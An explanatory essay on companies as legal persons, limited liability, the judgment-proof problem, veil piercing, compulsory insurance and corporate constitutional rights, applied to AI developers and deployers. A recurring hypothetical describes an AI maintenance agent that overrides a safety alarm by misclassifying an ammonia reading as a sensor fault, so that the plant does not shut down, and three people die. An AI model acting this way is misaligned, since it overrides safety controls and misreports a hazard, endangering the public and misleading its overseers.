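# Companies as Legal Persons and the Accountability of Firms That Build, Use or Are Run by AI

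## What does it mean for a company to be a person in law?

When lawyers call a company a person, they mean that it can own a factory, sign a lease, sue a customer and plead guilty to a crime in its own name, separately from the people who own it or work for it. Human beings are called natural persons, and "legal person" usually means anything else that can hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a state, a foundation or, most often, a company. The idea goes back to Roman law, and every Western legal system has it.

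Companies build and use most AI systems. Someone harmed by an AI system will therefore usually be claiming against a company, and a prosecutor who suspects a crime will often be investigating one. Companies are awkward defendants because they cannot be imprisoned and their owners do not normally have to pay their debts.

### Personhood as a bundle

Most lawyers have treated personhood as all or nothing, so that whatever holds a right or a duty is a person and everything else is a thing. Kurki, in *Legal Personhood* (2023), calls this the Orthodox View and points to cases that fit it badly. Enslaved people in the United States before the Civil War were property for most purposes, yet prosecutors could charge them with crimes and they could appeal their convictions. An outlaw in medieval England or Sweden had lost his rights, but nobody could own him, so he was neither a person nor a thing.

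Kurki prefers to treat personhood as a bundle of separate capacities, much as lawyers often treat ownership as a bundle of rights. Some are passive and require no understanding, such as owning property or counting as the victim of a crime. Others are active, chiefly making contracts for oneself and being held responsible for one's own wrongs. A newborn has only the passive ones. She can inherit a house, and a guardian can sue in her name if someone damages it, but she cannot sell it herself and no court will hold her responsible for anything. An adult normally has all the capacities. A company has most of them, but the ones it lacks are different from those a newborn lacks. It can make contracts and sue, as Novelli, Floridi and Sartor note in *AI as Legal Persons*, but it cannot be anyone's spouse or child, and European data protection law gives it no data protection rights.

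This view is vague, as Kurki admits, because no fixed number of capacities makes a thing a person. For companies, the vagueness does little harm. Nobody doubts that they are persons for most purposes, and real disputes are nearly always about one capacity at a time, such as whether a company can claim a particular right or commit a particular crime. Legislatures can also grant or withhold each capacity separately, so "should it be a person?" is rarely a precise enough question, for a company or for anything else.

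Being a person in law does not imply that a company is conscious or deserves moral concern. The philosopher John Dewey argued in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926) that "person" in law means whatever the law makes it mean, just as "dry" on a wine label has a meaning unrelated to the dryness of solids. The German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny had already dropped the older term "moral person" for companies and similar bodies, partly because he thought the concept had nothing to do with morality, according to Fleischer's *Große Debatten im Gesellschaftsrecht* (2023).

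*From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman 2026) distinguishes two broad reasons to grant legal personhood. The first is instrumental. Companies are persons because it is useful to have a single entity that can own things and answer for debts. The second is inherent, and applies to human beings, who are persons because they matter morally for their own sake. Lawmakers have also recognised temples in India and a river in New Zealand as persons, without requiring proof that the river could think. A few philosophers argue that companies are moral persons too, but a court can enforce a company's lease without deciding whether that is true.

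### The people inside

A company acts through human beings in four main roles. Shareholders put in money and own shares in return. They elect the directors, vote on a few large decisions such as a merger, and receive part of any profits the company pays out. Holding shares does not entitle them to run the business or make them owners of its buildings or bank accounts, which belong to the company. Directors sit on the board, set the company's general direction, and choose and supervise the officers. Officers, such as the chief executive and the head of finance, run the company from day to day. Employees do the work under the officers' direction.

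One human being can fill several of these roles, and in a small business often fills all of them. Under British law, a company needs only one shareholder and one director, according to *How Organizations Shape Corporate Law*.

People's roles in a company matter for accountability because courts do not treat everyone's acts and thoughts alike. In 1957, the English judge Lord Denning wrote that some of a company's people are "nothing more than hands to do the work", while its directors and managers are its mind and will (quoted in Petrin, 2013, *Reconceptualizing the Theory of the Firm*). The rules of attribution determine whose acts and thoughts count as the company's own.

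### Some vocabulary

Liability comes in two broad kinds, civil and criminal, and the same event can lead to both. In a civil case one party sues another, usually for money, and wins by showing that its account is more likely true than not. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask the court to punish.

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. The most common tort is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the driver has committed a tort, and the driver's employer will normally have to pay as well, even if its managers did nothing wrong. This is called vicarious liability, and it makes an employer or other principal liable for wrongs committed by those who work for it. Strict liability applies even when nobody was at fault. For example, a firm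 that blasts rock with explosives may have to pay for damage to a neighbour's house even if its staff took every precaution.

Most crimes, by contrast, require a guilty mind (*mens rea*), meaning that the accused intended the harm, knew of it, or recklessly ignored the risk. A company has no mind in the ordinary sense, so a prosecutor generally has to attribute to it the state of mind of someone inside it.

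In AI, the developer is the company that builds a model or system, and the deployer is the company that uses it in its own business. A hospital that licenses a program for reading X-rays is a deployer. A company that builds a chatbot and uses it to answer its own customers is both developer and deployer.

In outline, and for American law, an adult and a company compare like this:

| | Human adult | Company |
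|---|---|---|
| Owning property | Yes | Yes |
| Making contracts | Yes | Yes, through people with authority to act for it |
| Suing | Yes | Yes |
| Speaking | Yes, with constitutional protection | Yes, with much of the same protection |
| Voting in public elections | Yes, if a citizen | No |
| Refusing to testify against itself | Yes | No |
| Paying fines | Yes | Yes |
| Going to jail | Yes | No |
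| Dying | Yes | Only if its owners, a court or the state dissolve it |

The last row reflects a larger difference between companies and human beings. Alexander and Simon (2026) point out in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that when the state issues a birth certificate, it recognises that a human being is already a person rather than making them one. A company, by contrast, comes into being by registration, and the state that registered it can dissolve it. In practice the state must follow a legal process first, but the company has no right to exist comparable to a human being's.

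### Fiction, aggregate or real entity

What, if anything, stands behind the company's name? Lawyers have fought over this since the nineteenth century, and three answers have survived.

Savigny gave the classic version of the fiction theory in 1840. He argued that only individual human beings have a natural capacity for rights, which their bodily presence proves. An association has no body, so only the state can give it this capacity, by pretending for the purposes of property law that a further person exists. Fleischer notes that Savigny was thinking mainly of towns and villages rather than companies with shareholders. Under this theory, an invented person cannot have a guilty mind, so it cannot commit a crime or any tort that depends on fault, and the law has to pursue the human beings who acted. Strict liability was the exception, since it requires no state of mind. According to Petrin,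 Savigny helped to draft the Prussian statute of 1838 that imposed strict liability on railway companies.

According to the aggregate theory, a company is simply its members, who have agreed to act together under one name. Gindis (2009) dates the theory's popularity to the second half of the nineteenth century. A federal court in California relied on it in the *Railroad Tax Cases* of 1882, reasoning that people do not forfeit the constitutional protection of their property by joining a corporation. The theory is less able to explain why members do not owe the company's debts. Dewey raised another problem for it. Married women could not make contracts under the old common law, but if several of them had managed to form a corporation, hardly anyone would conclude that the corporation could not make contracts either.

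Otto von Gierke, Savigny's opponent, held that organisations are real. People form them, they develop a will and a life of their own, and they exist before the law recognises them, although Gierke accepted that the state decides whether to do so. He mocked the fictional person as a bloodless ghost and a scarecrow. On his real entity theory, a company acts through its "organs", meaning its senior people, and a tort or crime they commit in that capacity is also the company's. A junior employee's wrongdoing is not treated as the company's own in this way. The theory's present-day defenders have dropped the idea of a group mind. *Real Entity Theory Without Metaphysics* (2025) keeps only the claim that organisations are social facts with their own structures, and treats the company as the legal vehicle that an organisation uses.

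A wartime lawsuit shows how widely the results of the three can differ. In October 1914, weeks after Britain and Germany went to war, an English-registered company that sold German tyres sued the carmaker Daimler over £5,605 in unpaid bills. A German manufacturer held 23,398 of the company's 25,000 shares, other Germans held all but one of the rest, and every director was German. Daimler argued that paying the debt would be trading with the enemy. In *Daimler Company, Limited v. Continental Tyre and Rubber Company (Great Britain), Limited* (1916), the judges in the House of Lords gave three different answers to whether the company was an enemy.

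Lord Shaw and Lord Parmoor thought the company was not an enemy. It was registered and did business in England, and Shaw thought the wartime legislation made that decisive. This reasoning follows the fiction theory, in which a company is what the statute makes it. Lord Halsbury thought the company plainly was an enemy. He took the aggregate view, seeing a partnership of Germans behind the English name, and compared paying them through the company to handing over gold and pleading that the bag was English. Lord Parker, with whom most of the judges agreed, asked who actually controlled the company's affairs. If those people lived in Germany or took instructions from the enemy, the company had an enemy character, and the nationality of the shareholders was only evidence on that point. Parker's view is the closest to Gierke's, since he looked to the company's organs and to whoever could appoint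 and dismiss them, but it fits only loosely, because he also wrote that a company in itself is incapable of loyalty or enmity. No judge named a theory in his answer. They threw the case out in any event, because nobody with authority to sue for the company had started it.

Halsbury's answer is the odd one, because in 1897 he had written that a company, once properly formed, must be treated like any other independent person, whatever the motives of the people who formed it. In 1916 he looked past a company to the people behind it. He seems to have reached the result first and the theory second, and Petrin thinks the theories generally work this way. After 150 years of argument, he says, the choice among them depends on the values and policy aims of whoever is choosing. Avi-Yonah, in *The Cyclical Transformations of the Corporate Form*, finds that the real entity theory has won each time the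 role of the corporation shifted, from Roman times onward, which is better evidence that the theory is useful than that it is true. Dewey observed that courts and legislators do their work without agreeing on any theory.

Still, the old dispute has influenced the law of wrongdoing. Savigny would blame only the guilty human being. Gierke would also blame the company if a senior person was at fault. Both assumed that a human being had committed the wrong, which was a safe assumption in the nineteenth century.

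### The cold-storage company

Suppose a cold-storage company licenses an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself, from a much larger AI developer. (In law, an "agent" is someone with authority to act for another. The software industry's use of the word doesn't determine whether a program is one.) The company puts the program in charge of maintenance at its warehouses and instructs it to avoid unnecessary shutdowns.

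One night a sensor detects ammonia, the refrigeration plant's coolant. According to its log, the program calculates that the alarm will force a costly shutdown, then classifies the reading as a sensor fault and switches the alarm off. The leak kills three people in neighbouring houses and injures forty. No employee ordered this or knew of it. The operations manager had stopped reading the logs months before, and the directors had never discussed the system. In the manual, the developer had warned in general terms against letting the program control safety equipment unsupervised. The harm comes to about $80 million, and the company has $10 million.

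## Who pays when a company causes more harm than it can afford?

If a court finds the cold-storage company liable for the $80 million of harm, the neighbours can share the $10 million it has, or 12.5 cents for each dollar they lost. They will get less if a bank has a mortgage on the warehouses, because the bank is repaid first. The shareholders lose what they paid for their shares, but nobody can make them pay the other $70 million out of their own money.

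A person who did the same damage would have more to lose than a shareholder, who can lose only what she invested. If one man had owned the warehouses in his own name, the neighbours could have claimed his house and savings as well as the business. Bankruptcy would eventually limit their claims, since it lets a person give up most of what he owns and start again free of most old debts. The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), note that this fresh start gives people a reason to go on working, a purpose that corporate bankruptcy does not serve.

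### The bootmaker's company

The leading case on this separation concerns Aron Salomon, a bootmaker who had been in business in London for more than thirty years when his sons began pressing him for a share of the firm. In 1892 he sold it to a new company. The Companies Act of 1862 required seven shareholders, so Salomon, his wife, a daughter and four sons took one share each, and he took 20,000 more. The price was over £39,000, which one judge later attributed to "the sanguine expectations of a fond owner". Besides the shares, Salomon received about £1,000 in cash and £10,000 in debentures, which are loan notes with a first claim on the company's property, so he would be paid before ordinary creditors if the company failed.

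The company soon failed as the boot trade slumped, workers went on strike and the warehouses filled with unsold stock. Salomon borrowed £5,000 from a lender against his debentures and put the money into the company, but it missed the interest payments. The sale of the company's assets repaid the lender and left about £1,055, which Salomon claimed under the debentures. That would leave nothing for the unsecured creditors, who were owed £7,733.

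The liquidator, who was winding up the company, tried to make Salomon pay its debts. The trial judge agreed that the company was only Salomon's agent, and that a principal must cover the debts his agent runs up for him. The Court of Appeal instead called the company his trustee and thought the arrangement was a device to defraud creditors. In *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897), all six judges in the House of Lords disagreed. The Act required seven shareholders with at least one share each, but they did not have to be independent of one another or have a serious stake. Lord Halsbury thought the agency argument contradicted itself. If the company existed, the business belonged to it and not to Salomon, and if it did not exist, it could not be his agent. Salomon, who was by then a pauper, did not have to pay.

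The judges had some sympathy for the creditors, but Lord Macnaghten wrote that they had "only themselves to blame". They knew they were dealing with a limited company and could have looked up its owners in a public register. This reasoning is fair to a leather merchant who sold on credit, because he could have asked for cash, charged more, or demanded Salomon's personal guarantee. Someone living downwind of an ammonia tank never chose to deal with the company, yet limited liability applies to her claim too. Hansmann and Kraakman suspect that nineteenth-century lawmakers chose a rule that suited contracts and applied it to torts without much thought, at a time when few accidents were large enough to ruin a big company.

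Besides limited liability, a separate legal person provides a second shield, which protects the company's assets from its owners' personal creditors. *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire, 2006) calls this entity shielding and argues that it has mattered more than limited liability, both economically and historically. If a shareholder of the cold-storage company runs up gambling debts, her creditors can take her shares, but they cannot seize the company's equipment or force the sale of a warehouse. A bank can therefore lend to the company without investigating its shareholders' personal finances. Entity shielding also helps accident victims, because it keeps the company's $10 million for people with claims against the company. A legislature could abolish limited liability for torts without changing entity shielding.

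### The judgment-proof problem

Limited liability also affects how carefully a company behaves before anyone is hurt. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, starts from the fact that nobody can pay more than they have. For someone with $30,000, causing $100,000 of harm is no more expensive than causing $30,000 of harm. A firm with assets *A* and a probability *p* of causing harm *H* will therefore value the risk at

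*p* × the smaller of *H* and *A*

while the expected cost to society is *p* × *H*.

A firm with $100 million in assets might have a 1% chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of harm. A $3 million precaution would remove the risk. The precaution is worth $10 million to society (1% of $1 billion), so the firm ought to take it. But it is worth only $1 million to the firm (1% of $100 million), because the firm can't lose more than its assets. If the firm cares only about money, it won't take the precaution. It would need $300 million in assets to break even on it.

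The same arithmetic gives firms a reason to enter businesses that should not exist. Suppose a business would earn $4 million and no precaution is available. After allowing for the risk to the firm's assets, its owners expect to come out $3 million ahead, while society as a whole expects to lose $6 million.

Shavell's full model lets the firm choose how much care to take. Let *x* be the amount spent on care and *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, but by less with each extra dollar. If an accident causes harm *H*, the expected total cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, which is lowest when the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by one dollar. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral firm whose assets *A* are less than *H* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* instead, because it can lose no more than *A*. It therefore spends too little on care, and nothing at all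 if *A* is small enough.

Negligence law does somewhat better, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the accident happens. Suppose the $3 million precaution only halves the risk, to 0.5%, and the firm has $400 million. The precaution still reduces expected harm by $5 million, so a court would expect the firm to take it. The firm would decline under strict liability, where the precaution saves it only $2 million, but accept under negligence, where it saves the whole $4 million the firm would otherwise expect to lose. A firm with only $100 million would decline under either rule.

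Owners can also deliberately reduce *A*. They can have the company borrow heavily against its assets, since secured lenders are paid before tort victims, much as Salomon's debentures ranked ahead of his suppliers. They can also dissolve the company and take out the money. Hansmann and Kraakman report that American states commonly let victims pursue former shareholders for three to five years after dissolution, but a toxic product may take far longer to make anyone ill.

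Hansmann and Kraakman think that counting bankruptcies understates the problem. When they wrote, torts had bankrupted few publicly traded companies outside the asbestos industry. But if a company worth $3 billion does $10 billion of harm, its victims may settle for $2.5 billion rather than risk a trial that could win them at most $3 billion. The company survives, and nobody records that three-quarters of the harm went unpaid. The shortfall was easier to see with asbestos, where the trust that took over Johns-Manville's claims received $1.7 billion and ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims.

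### Parents and subsidiaries

A company that controls another company is its parent, and the company it controls is a subsidiary. *Salomon* applies to parent companies too, so a group worth $50 billion can put its most dangerous plant in a subsidiary worth $50 million and risk only the $50 million. As Belenzon, Lee and Patacconi point out in *Towards a Legal Theory of the Firm*, the common defence that limited liability protects small investors who have no say in the business is much weaker when the owner is another company. Countries differ considerably in how far they protect parents.

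Sometimes a parent company is liable for what it did itself. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the federal government wanted a parent company to help pay for cleaning up a polluted chemical plant in Michigan that its subsidiary had owned. The statute, CERCLA, imposes the cost on whoever "operated" the site, among others. The Supreme Court held that the parent has to pay if it ran the plant itself, in particular its handling of pollution, or if a court pierces the corporate veil and makes it liable for the subsidiary's debts. Ordinary supervision of a subsidiary does not make the parent an operator. Courts also presume that a director of both companies acts for the subsidiary when dealing with its business. But one of the parent's managers, who had no job at the subsidiary, had played a prominent part in handling the plant's toxic waste, so the Court sent the case back for the lower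 courts to examine his role.

The ruling also provided a natural experiment, since some federal appeal courts had previously been readier than others to make parents pay. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with subsidiaries whose parents already had it. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where protection increased. The subsidiaries did not produce more, but they seem to have spent less on pollution control. Akey and Appel found that the increase came from the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's model would predict. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* associates each extra layer of companies in a group with 39% more toxic emissions. That is only a correlation, and groups may add layers around plants that were already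 dirty.

### Piercing the veil

American courts pierce the veil under state law, and the wording of the test varies by state. Most courts ask whether the owner and the company were separate in practice, and look for mixed bank accounts, missing records and a lack of capital. They then ask whether respecting the separation would lead to fraud or injustice. Too little capital is rarely enough by itself to make an owner liable. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi injured a pedestrian. The owner, Carlton, had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the $10,000 of insurance that the law required. New York's highest court refused to hold him personally liable merely because the companies had so little capital.

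English courts are even less willing to pierce the veil. Since *Prest v. Petrodel* (2013), they have generally done so only when someone uses a company to evade an obligation they already have. A group that puts a dangerous new project in a separate company is not evading an existing obligation, because the project hasn't hurt anyone yet.

It is hard to say how often piercing succeeds. Robert Thompson's 1991 study of about 1,600 American decisions found that courts pierced the veil in about 40% of them. The rate was about 31% in tort cases and about 42% in contract cases, which is odd because contract creditors can protect themselves. Peter Oh's later count of about 2,900 decisions put the overall rate at nearly half and did not find that gap. Neither study's overall rate is the chance that a typical victim will succeed, because most disputes never produce a published decision. Thompson also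 found that courts sometimes pierced the veil of companies with few shareholders, but never to reach the shareholders of a publicly traded company.

Millon (2007), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, found the case law incoherent and unpredictable. Little had changed by April 2026, when Douglas Barnard and Oh wrote on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog that nobody knows when or why a court will pierce the corporate veil. A safety manager can hardly take such an unpredictable rule into account when deciding whether to buy a second alarm.

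### Making shareholders pay

Hansmann and Kraakman would drop limited liability for torts and keep it for contracts. Shareholders would pay whatever part of a tort judgment the company could not, in proportion to their shares. Suppose a hotel fire does $200 million more damage than the hotel company can pay for. A rich investor who owns 5% of the company would owe $10 million. Under joint and several liability, the rule for business partners, the victims could collect the whole $200 million from her if the other owners had no money. To stop shareholders from avoiding liability by selling after an accident, the bill would go to whoever held the shares when the victims sued or when managers learned that claims were likely, whichever came first.

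In the worked example, the shareholders would have to pay the remaining $900 million. The expected cost of the risk to the company and its shareholders together would again be $10 million, so the shareholders would want managers to spend the $3 million.

The traditional objection to unlimited shareholder liability is that people would stop investing. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) set out Henry Manne's version in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*. If every share put an investor's whole fortune at risk, wealthy people would not make small investments. They would buy into fewer companies and watch each one more closely, and large companies with many small shareholders could not exist. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that this is true of joint and several liability but not of their proportional rule. If a company caused uncovered harm worth five times its own value, someone with $5,000 in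 its shares would owe $25,000, which would hurt but not ruin an investor with a $100,000 portfolio. California had proportional unlimited liability from 1849 to 1931 and still industrialised. This is some evidence that the rule does not stop investment, but torts big enough to bankrupt a large company were rare then, so the rule was seldom severely tested.

Collecting the money from shareholders is harder. Janet Cooper Alexander argued that a state could not impose the rule by itself, because its courts often lack power over shareholders who live elsewhere, though a federal statute might work. Joseph Grundfest thought investors would use the financial markets to avoid liability anyway. Shares in dangerous companies would pass to investors who could not be made to pay, such as foreigners beyond the reach of American courts. Everyone else would hold options or convertible bonds, which can pay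 off much as shares do without the liability.

Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, answered that courts could treat such substitutes as shares when companies used them to escape liability. They found foreign shareholders the most difficult problem. For risky industries, they suggested requiring at least 60% of shareholders to be investors whom American courts can reach, but exempting companies that carry a great deal of insurance. They conceded a lot with this suggestion, because one of their main reasons for preferring shareholder liability to compulsory insurance was that regulators are bad at setting the right level of insurance for each industry. Under their rule, regulators would still have to choose the industries and set an insurance level, if only a rough one.

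In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026) calls limited liability for torts "one of mankind's dumbest mistakes" and would pursue whoever controls the company instead. That would usually take one lawsuit rather than thousands. Owners anywhere in the world would have to accept the jurisdiction of American courts, and LoPucki would bar those who did not pay from doing business in the United States. The plan looks strongest against parent companies and dominant founders. It is less clear how much it would add when thousands of small investors own a company and none controls it.

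### Insurance and minimum capital

Limited liability remains the rule, so most practical remedies try to ensure that the company itself can pay. The firm in the worked example will not buy insurance voluntarily, because a full policy would cost at least $10 million and nine-tenths of that would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. The table shows what the firm would do under different rules, assuming that an insurer charges exactly the expected loss.

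| Rule | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Does the firm take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | $1 million | $3 million | No |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can check | $10 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, and the insurer cannot check | $10 million | $13 million | No |
| At least $500 million in capital | $5 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Shareholders owe the rest and can pay it | $10 million | $3 million | Yes |

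Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the precaution and can lower the premium when it has. Otherwise the insurer assumes it hasn't and charges $10 million either way, so the firm gains nothing by spending $3 million on the precaution. Insurance can then do harm, because a firm with $400 million that would have taken the precaution to protect its own money loses that reason once an insurer bears the loss. Shavell thinks insurers can check equipment more easily than behaviour, such as how well a power company trains its operators. Even a badly priced policy has some use. A business that earns $4 million cannot afford a $10 million premium, so it never opens, and the insurer pays victims of the businesses that do.

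A minimum capital requirement is cruder because a regulator would need to know the odds, the harm and the price of the precaution to set it correctly. In this example, anything above $300 million is enough to make the precaution worthwhile. If the regulator demands $1 billion to be safe, it shuts out firms that could easily afford the $10 million expected cost but cannot raise the billion. Shavell (2005) also stresses this drawback in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. If the regulator asks for too little, firms can meet the requirement and still be unable to pay for the harm they cause, as Carlton's taxi companies did. Simkovic, in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, argues that such rules would work better if policymakers knew more of what the industry knows.

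The best evidence for requiring companies to hold minimum capital or insurance comes from hazardous waste. In the 1970s, many small firms with hardly any capital ran the American industry. A 1976 statute then required minimum assets or insurance, and a second statute, CERCLA, widened liability in 1980. In some cases, courts extended that liability to customers, lenders and parent companies. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, the industry ended up with fewer, larger and better-funded firms. Because both statutes were in force, it is hard to tell how much of this change the capital and insurance requirements caused.

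### Thin deployers and rich developers

Suppose the cold-storage company's program had a 1% chance each year of causing the $80 million leak, an expected harm of $800,000 a year. Paying an employee $200,000 a year to read the logs every morning would have been well worth it if she had prevented the leak. But the company's own expected loss was only $100,000 a year, so on these figures the operations manager's neglect of the logs saved it money.

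AI could make such companies more common. A firm that rents its model and servers can do a lot of business while owning almost nothing. Some people argue that firms run by AI need limited liability too. Larger companies may also prefer that someone else take the risk. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil, which would help shield it from liability for spills. A company that wants the benefits of a risky AI agent could likewise hire a small contractor to run it.

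The victims' lawyers will look next to the developer, which has the money. Neither piercing the veil nor unlimited shareholder liability would help them, because the developer owns no shares in the cold-storage company. The developer would have to be liable in its own right. Hansmann and Kraakman suggest something similar for a chemical producer that ships toxic goods with a thinly funded trucking company. Making the producer liable gives it a reason to choose a better haulier.

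Extending liability to another party reduces risk, according to Shavell, to the extent that the party has money at stake and can control what the injurer does. An AI developer has the money but only partial control. It could design a program that cannot switch off a gas alarm, or license the program only to companies with insurance, but it cannot make the deployer's operations manager read logs. Making the developer liable would therefore encourage some of the right precautions, but the deployer would still have too little reason to take the rest.

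If the developer instead sets up a thinly funded subsidiary to run the warehouses, it becomes a shareholder, and a court could pierce the corporate veil. *Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution statute, but its reasoning would apply here fairly easily. If the developer's own engineers, who had no job at the subsidiary, decided how the program handled alarms, the victims could argue that the developer itself had caused the leak.

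Insurance could help with the cold-storage company if the insurer knew what to look for. The insurer could easily check that the warehouse had a second alarm that the program could not access. It would find it much harder to predict how the program would behave after its next update, but a premium that didn't reflect that risk would give nobody a reason to test the update.

A harm that killed everyone would leave nobody to sue, and some lesser harms would still exceed the value of any developer. For example, a developer worth $1 trillion might release a model with a 0.1% chance of helping someone start an epidemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $1 billion. In practice, the victims would be able to collect much less than $1 trillion, because most of a developer's market value reflects expected future profits,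 and those expectations would collapse after the epidemic. Under proportional shareholder liability, someone with $5,000 in the company would owe at least another $45,000, which many investors would be unable to pay. Insurers do not generally offer businesses unlimited cover. Fines are also limited by what the developer can pay, a problem known as the deterrence trap. Some scholars would therefore use punitive damages in smaller cases to charge developers for catastrophic risks in advance.

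The effectiveness of safety regulation does not depend on how much money a company has, provided the regulator can stop the company from operating until it complies. For example, a rule against letting AI agents switch off gas alarms binds a company with $10 million as firmly as one with $1 trillion. But the regulator has to know in advance which precautions to require, and a company that complies still has no reason to worry about harm it may cause beyond what it can pay for.

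## Which rights do companies share with people, and which do they lack?

A company can ask a court to strike down a safety rule for violating the company's constitutional rights, and AI companies have started to do so. The American Constitution never mentions companies, so the Supreme Court has had to decide, one clause at a time, whether words such as "person" and "the people" include them. When the Court has given companies a right, it has usually pointed to human beings who would lose something if the company had no protection, and has seldom held that a company deserves the right for its own sake.

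### From railway taxes to contraceptives

The Fourteenth Amendment (1868) forbids states to deny "any person" the equal protection of the laws. Its drafters mainly had in mind people newly freed from slavery, but railway companies soon invoked it too. California let most landowners deduct mortgages from the taxable value of their property but did not let railways do the same. The Southern Pacific Railroad withheld its taxes, arguing that it was a person and that the state had treated it unequally.

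*Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) is famous for accepting that the Fourteenth Amendment protects companies, although the Court's opinion does not discuss that argument. The railroad won because state officials had wrongly included its fences in the valuation. The statement about the amendment appears only in the headnote, a summary with no legal force written by the court reporter, Bancroft Davis. He recorded that Chief Justice Morrison Waite had told the lawyers before the argument that all the justices thought the amendment covered the railroad companies. When Davis asked whether to include the remark, Waite left it up to him and noted that the Court had avoided the constitutional question.

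Within a few years, judges were citing *Santa Clara* as if it had settled the matter. Because nobody gave a reason in 1886, we cannot tell whether the justices had in mind the company itself or its shareholders. Justice Stephen Field gave a reason in *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania* (1888), where he described corporations as merely associations of individuals doing business under a common name, a view known as the aggregate theory.

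Companies won free speech rights much later, and on different reasoning. In the 1970s Massachusetts made it a crime for banks and business companies to spend money on referendum campaigns that did not materially affect their business, and specified that a vote on personal income tax never did. The First National Bank of Boston and four other companies wanted to campaign against a graduated income tax. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Court struck the law down by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell thought the law plainly suppressed the kind of speech the First Amendment protects, because an argument about taxes can inform voters whoever makes it. His reasoning rested on the interests of listeners, who might have no connection with the bank, and he declined to decide whether companies have the same speech rights as people. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting,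 took the older view that a company is the state's creation and has only the rights its charter confers or its business needs.

*Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) extended corporate speech rights to candidate elections. A small non-profit corporation wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate, but federal law barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts shortly before an election. Another five-to-four majority held that the government cannot restrict independent political spending just because the spender is a corporation. Justice Anthony Kennedy relied partly on the interests of listeners, as Powell had, and partly on the right of citizens to speak through associations they form. The second argument suits a campaigning group better than a large business. As Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in dissent, it is hard to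 say who is speaking when a business pays for a political advertisement. Its shareholders usually have no part in the decision, and its managers may not know the shareholders' politics. Companies still may not give money directly to federal candidates.

*Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) concerned a statute, the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which limits the government's power to burden "a person's" exercise of religion. The family that owned Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops with about 13,000 employees, objected on religious grounds to paying for four kinds of contraceptive that federal rules required the company's health plan to cover. The Court ruled for the company. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that companies can do nothing apart from the people who own and run them, and that the law gives companies rights in order to protect those people.

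None of the four decisions depends on the real entity theory. One gave no reason, one relied on the interests of listeners, one on those of listeners and members, and one on those of owners.

### No right to silence

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from forcing a person to be a witness against himself in a criminal case, but this privilege does not extend to companies. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). A grand jury was investigating the tobacco trade for breaches of competition law, and Edwin Hale, an officer of a company that made liquorice paste for tobacco, refused to testify or hand over the company's papers. A statute already gave Hale himself immunity, and the Court held that he could not claim the privilege for the company. The justices reasoned that the state creates a company and grants its powers, so the state may inspect the company's books to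 see whether it has abused those powers.

In the same opinion, the Court held that the Fourth Amendment gives companies some protection against unreasonable searches, and that the demand for this company's papers was far too broad. To explain this protection, the justices described a company as an association of individuals under an assumed name. That is something like the aggregate theory, although they relied on something like the fiction theory to deny companies another right.

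*Braswell v. United States* (1988) applied the rule to a one-man business. Randy Braswell had traded in equipment, land and timber under his own name for fifteen years before he incorporated. When a grand jury demanded the records of his business, of which he was the sole shareholder, he argued that handing them over would incriminate him personally by showing that the records existed and that he had them. If he had never incorporated, he could have tried to prove this and might have been able to refuse. The Court held, five to four, that he had to produce the records as the company's representative, but that prosecutors could not tell a jury that he was the one who had produced them. The majority worried that a broader privilege would make white-collar crime much harder to prosecute, because most of the evidence is usually on paper.

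The privilege against self-incrimination is probably the most important right that AI companies lack. If a night manager at the cold-storage company had switched off the ammonia alarm, his testimony might have been the best evidence of what he knew, and he could have refused to give it. The program that switched it off left a log, which investigators can compel the company to produce. They can also compel the developer to produce its test results and its engineers' messages about the program's faults. Neither company can refuse on the ground that the records are incriminating.

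Under this rule, the operations manager can still refuse to testify about his own conduct, and companies keep the ordinary protection for confidential communications with their lawyers. Investigators can obtain only records that exist, and *Hale* does not require anyone to keep logs, so a legislature that wants this evidence has to require companies to record it. Logs are useful evidence but not conclusive, because a program's written explanation of a decision may not accurately describe how the program reached it.

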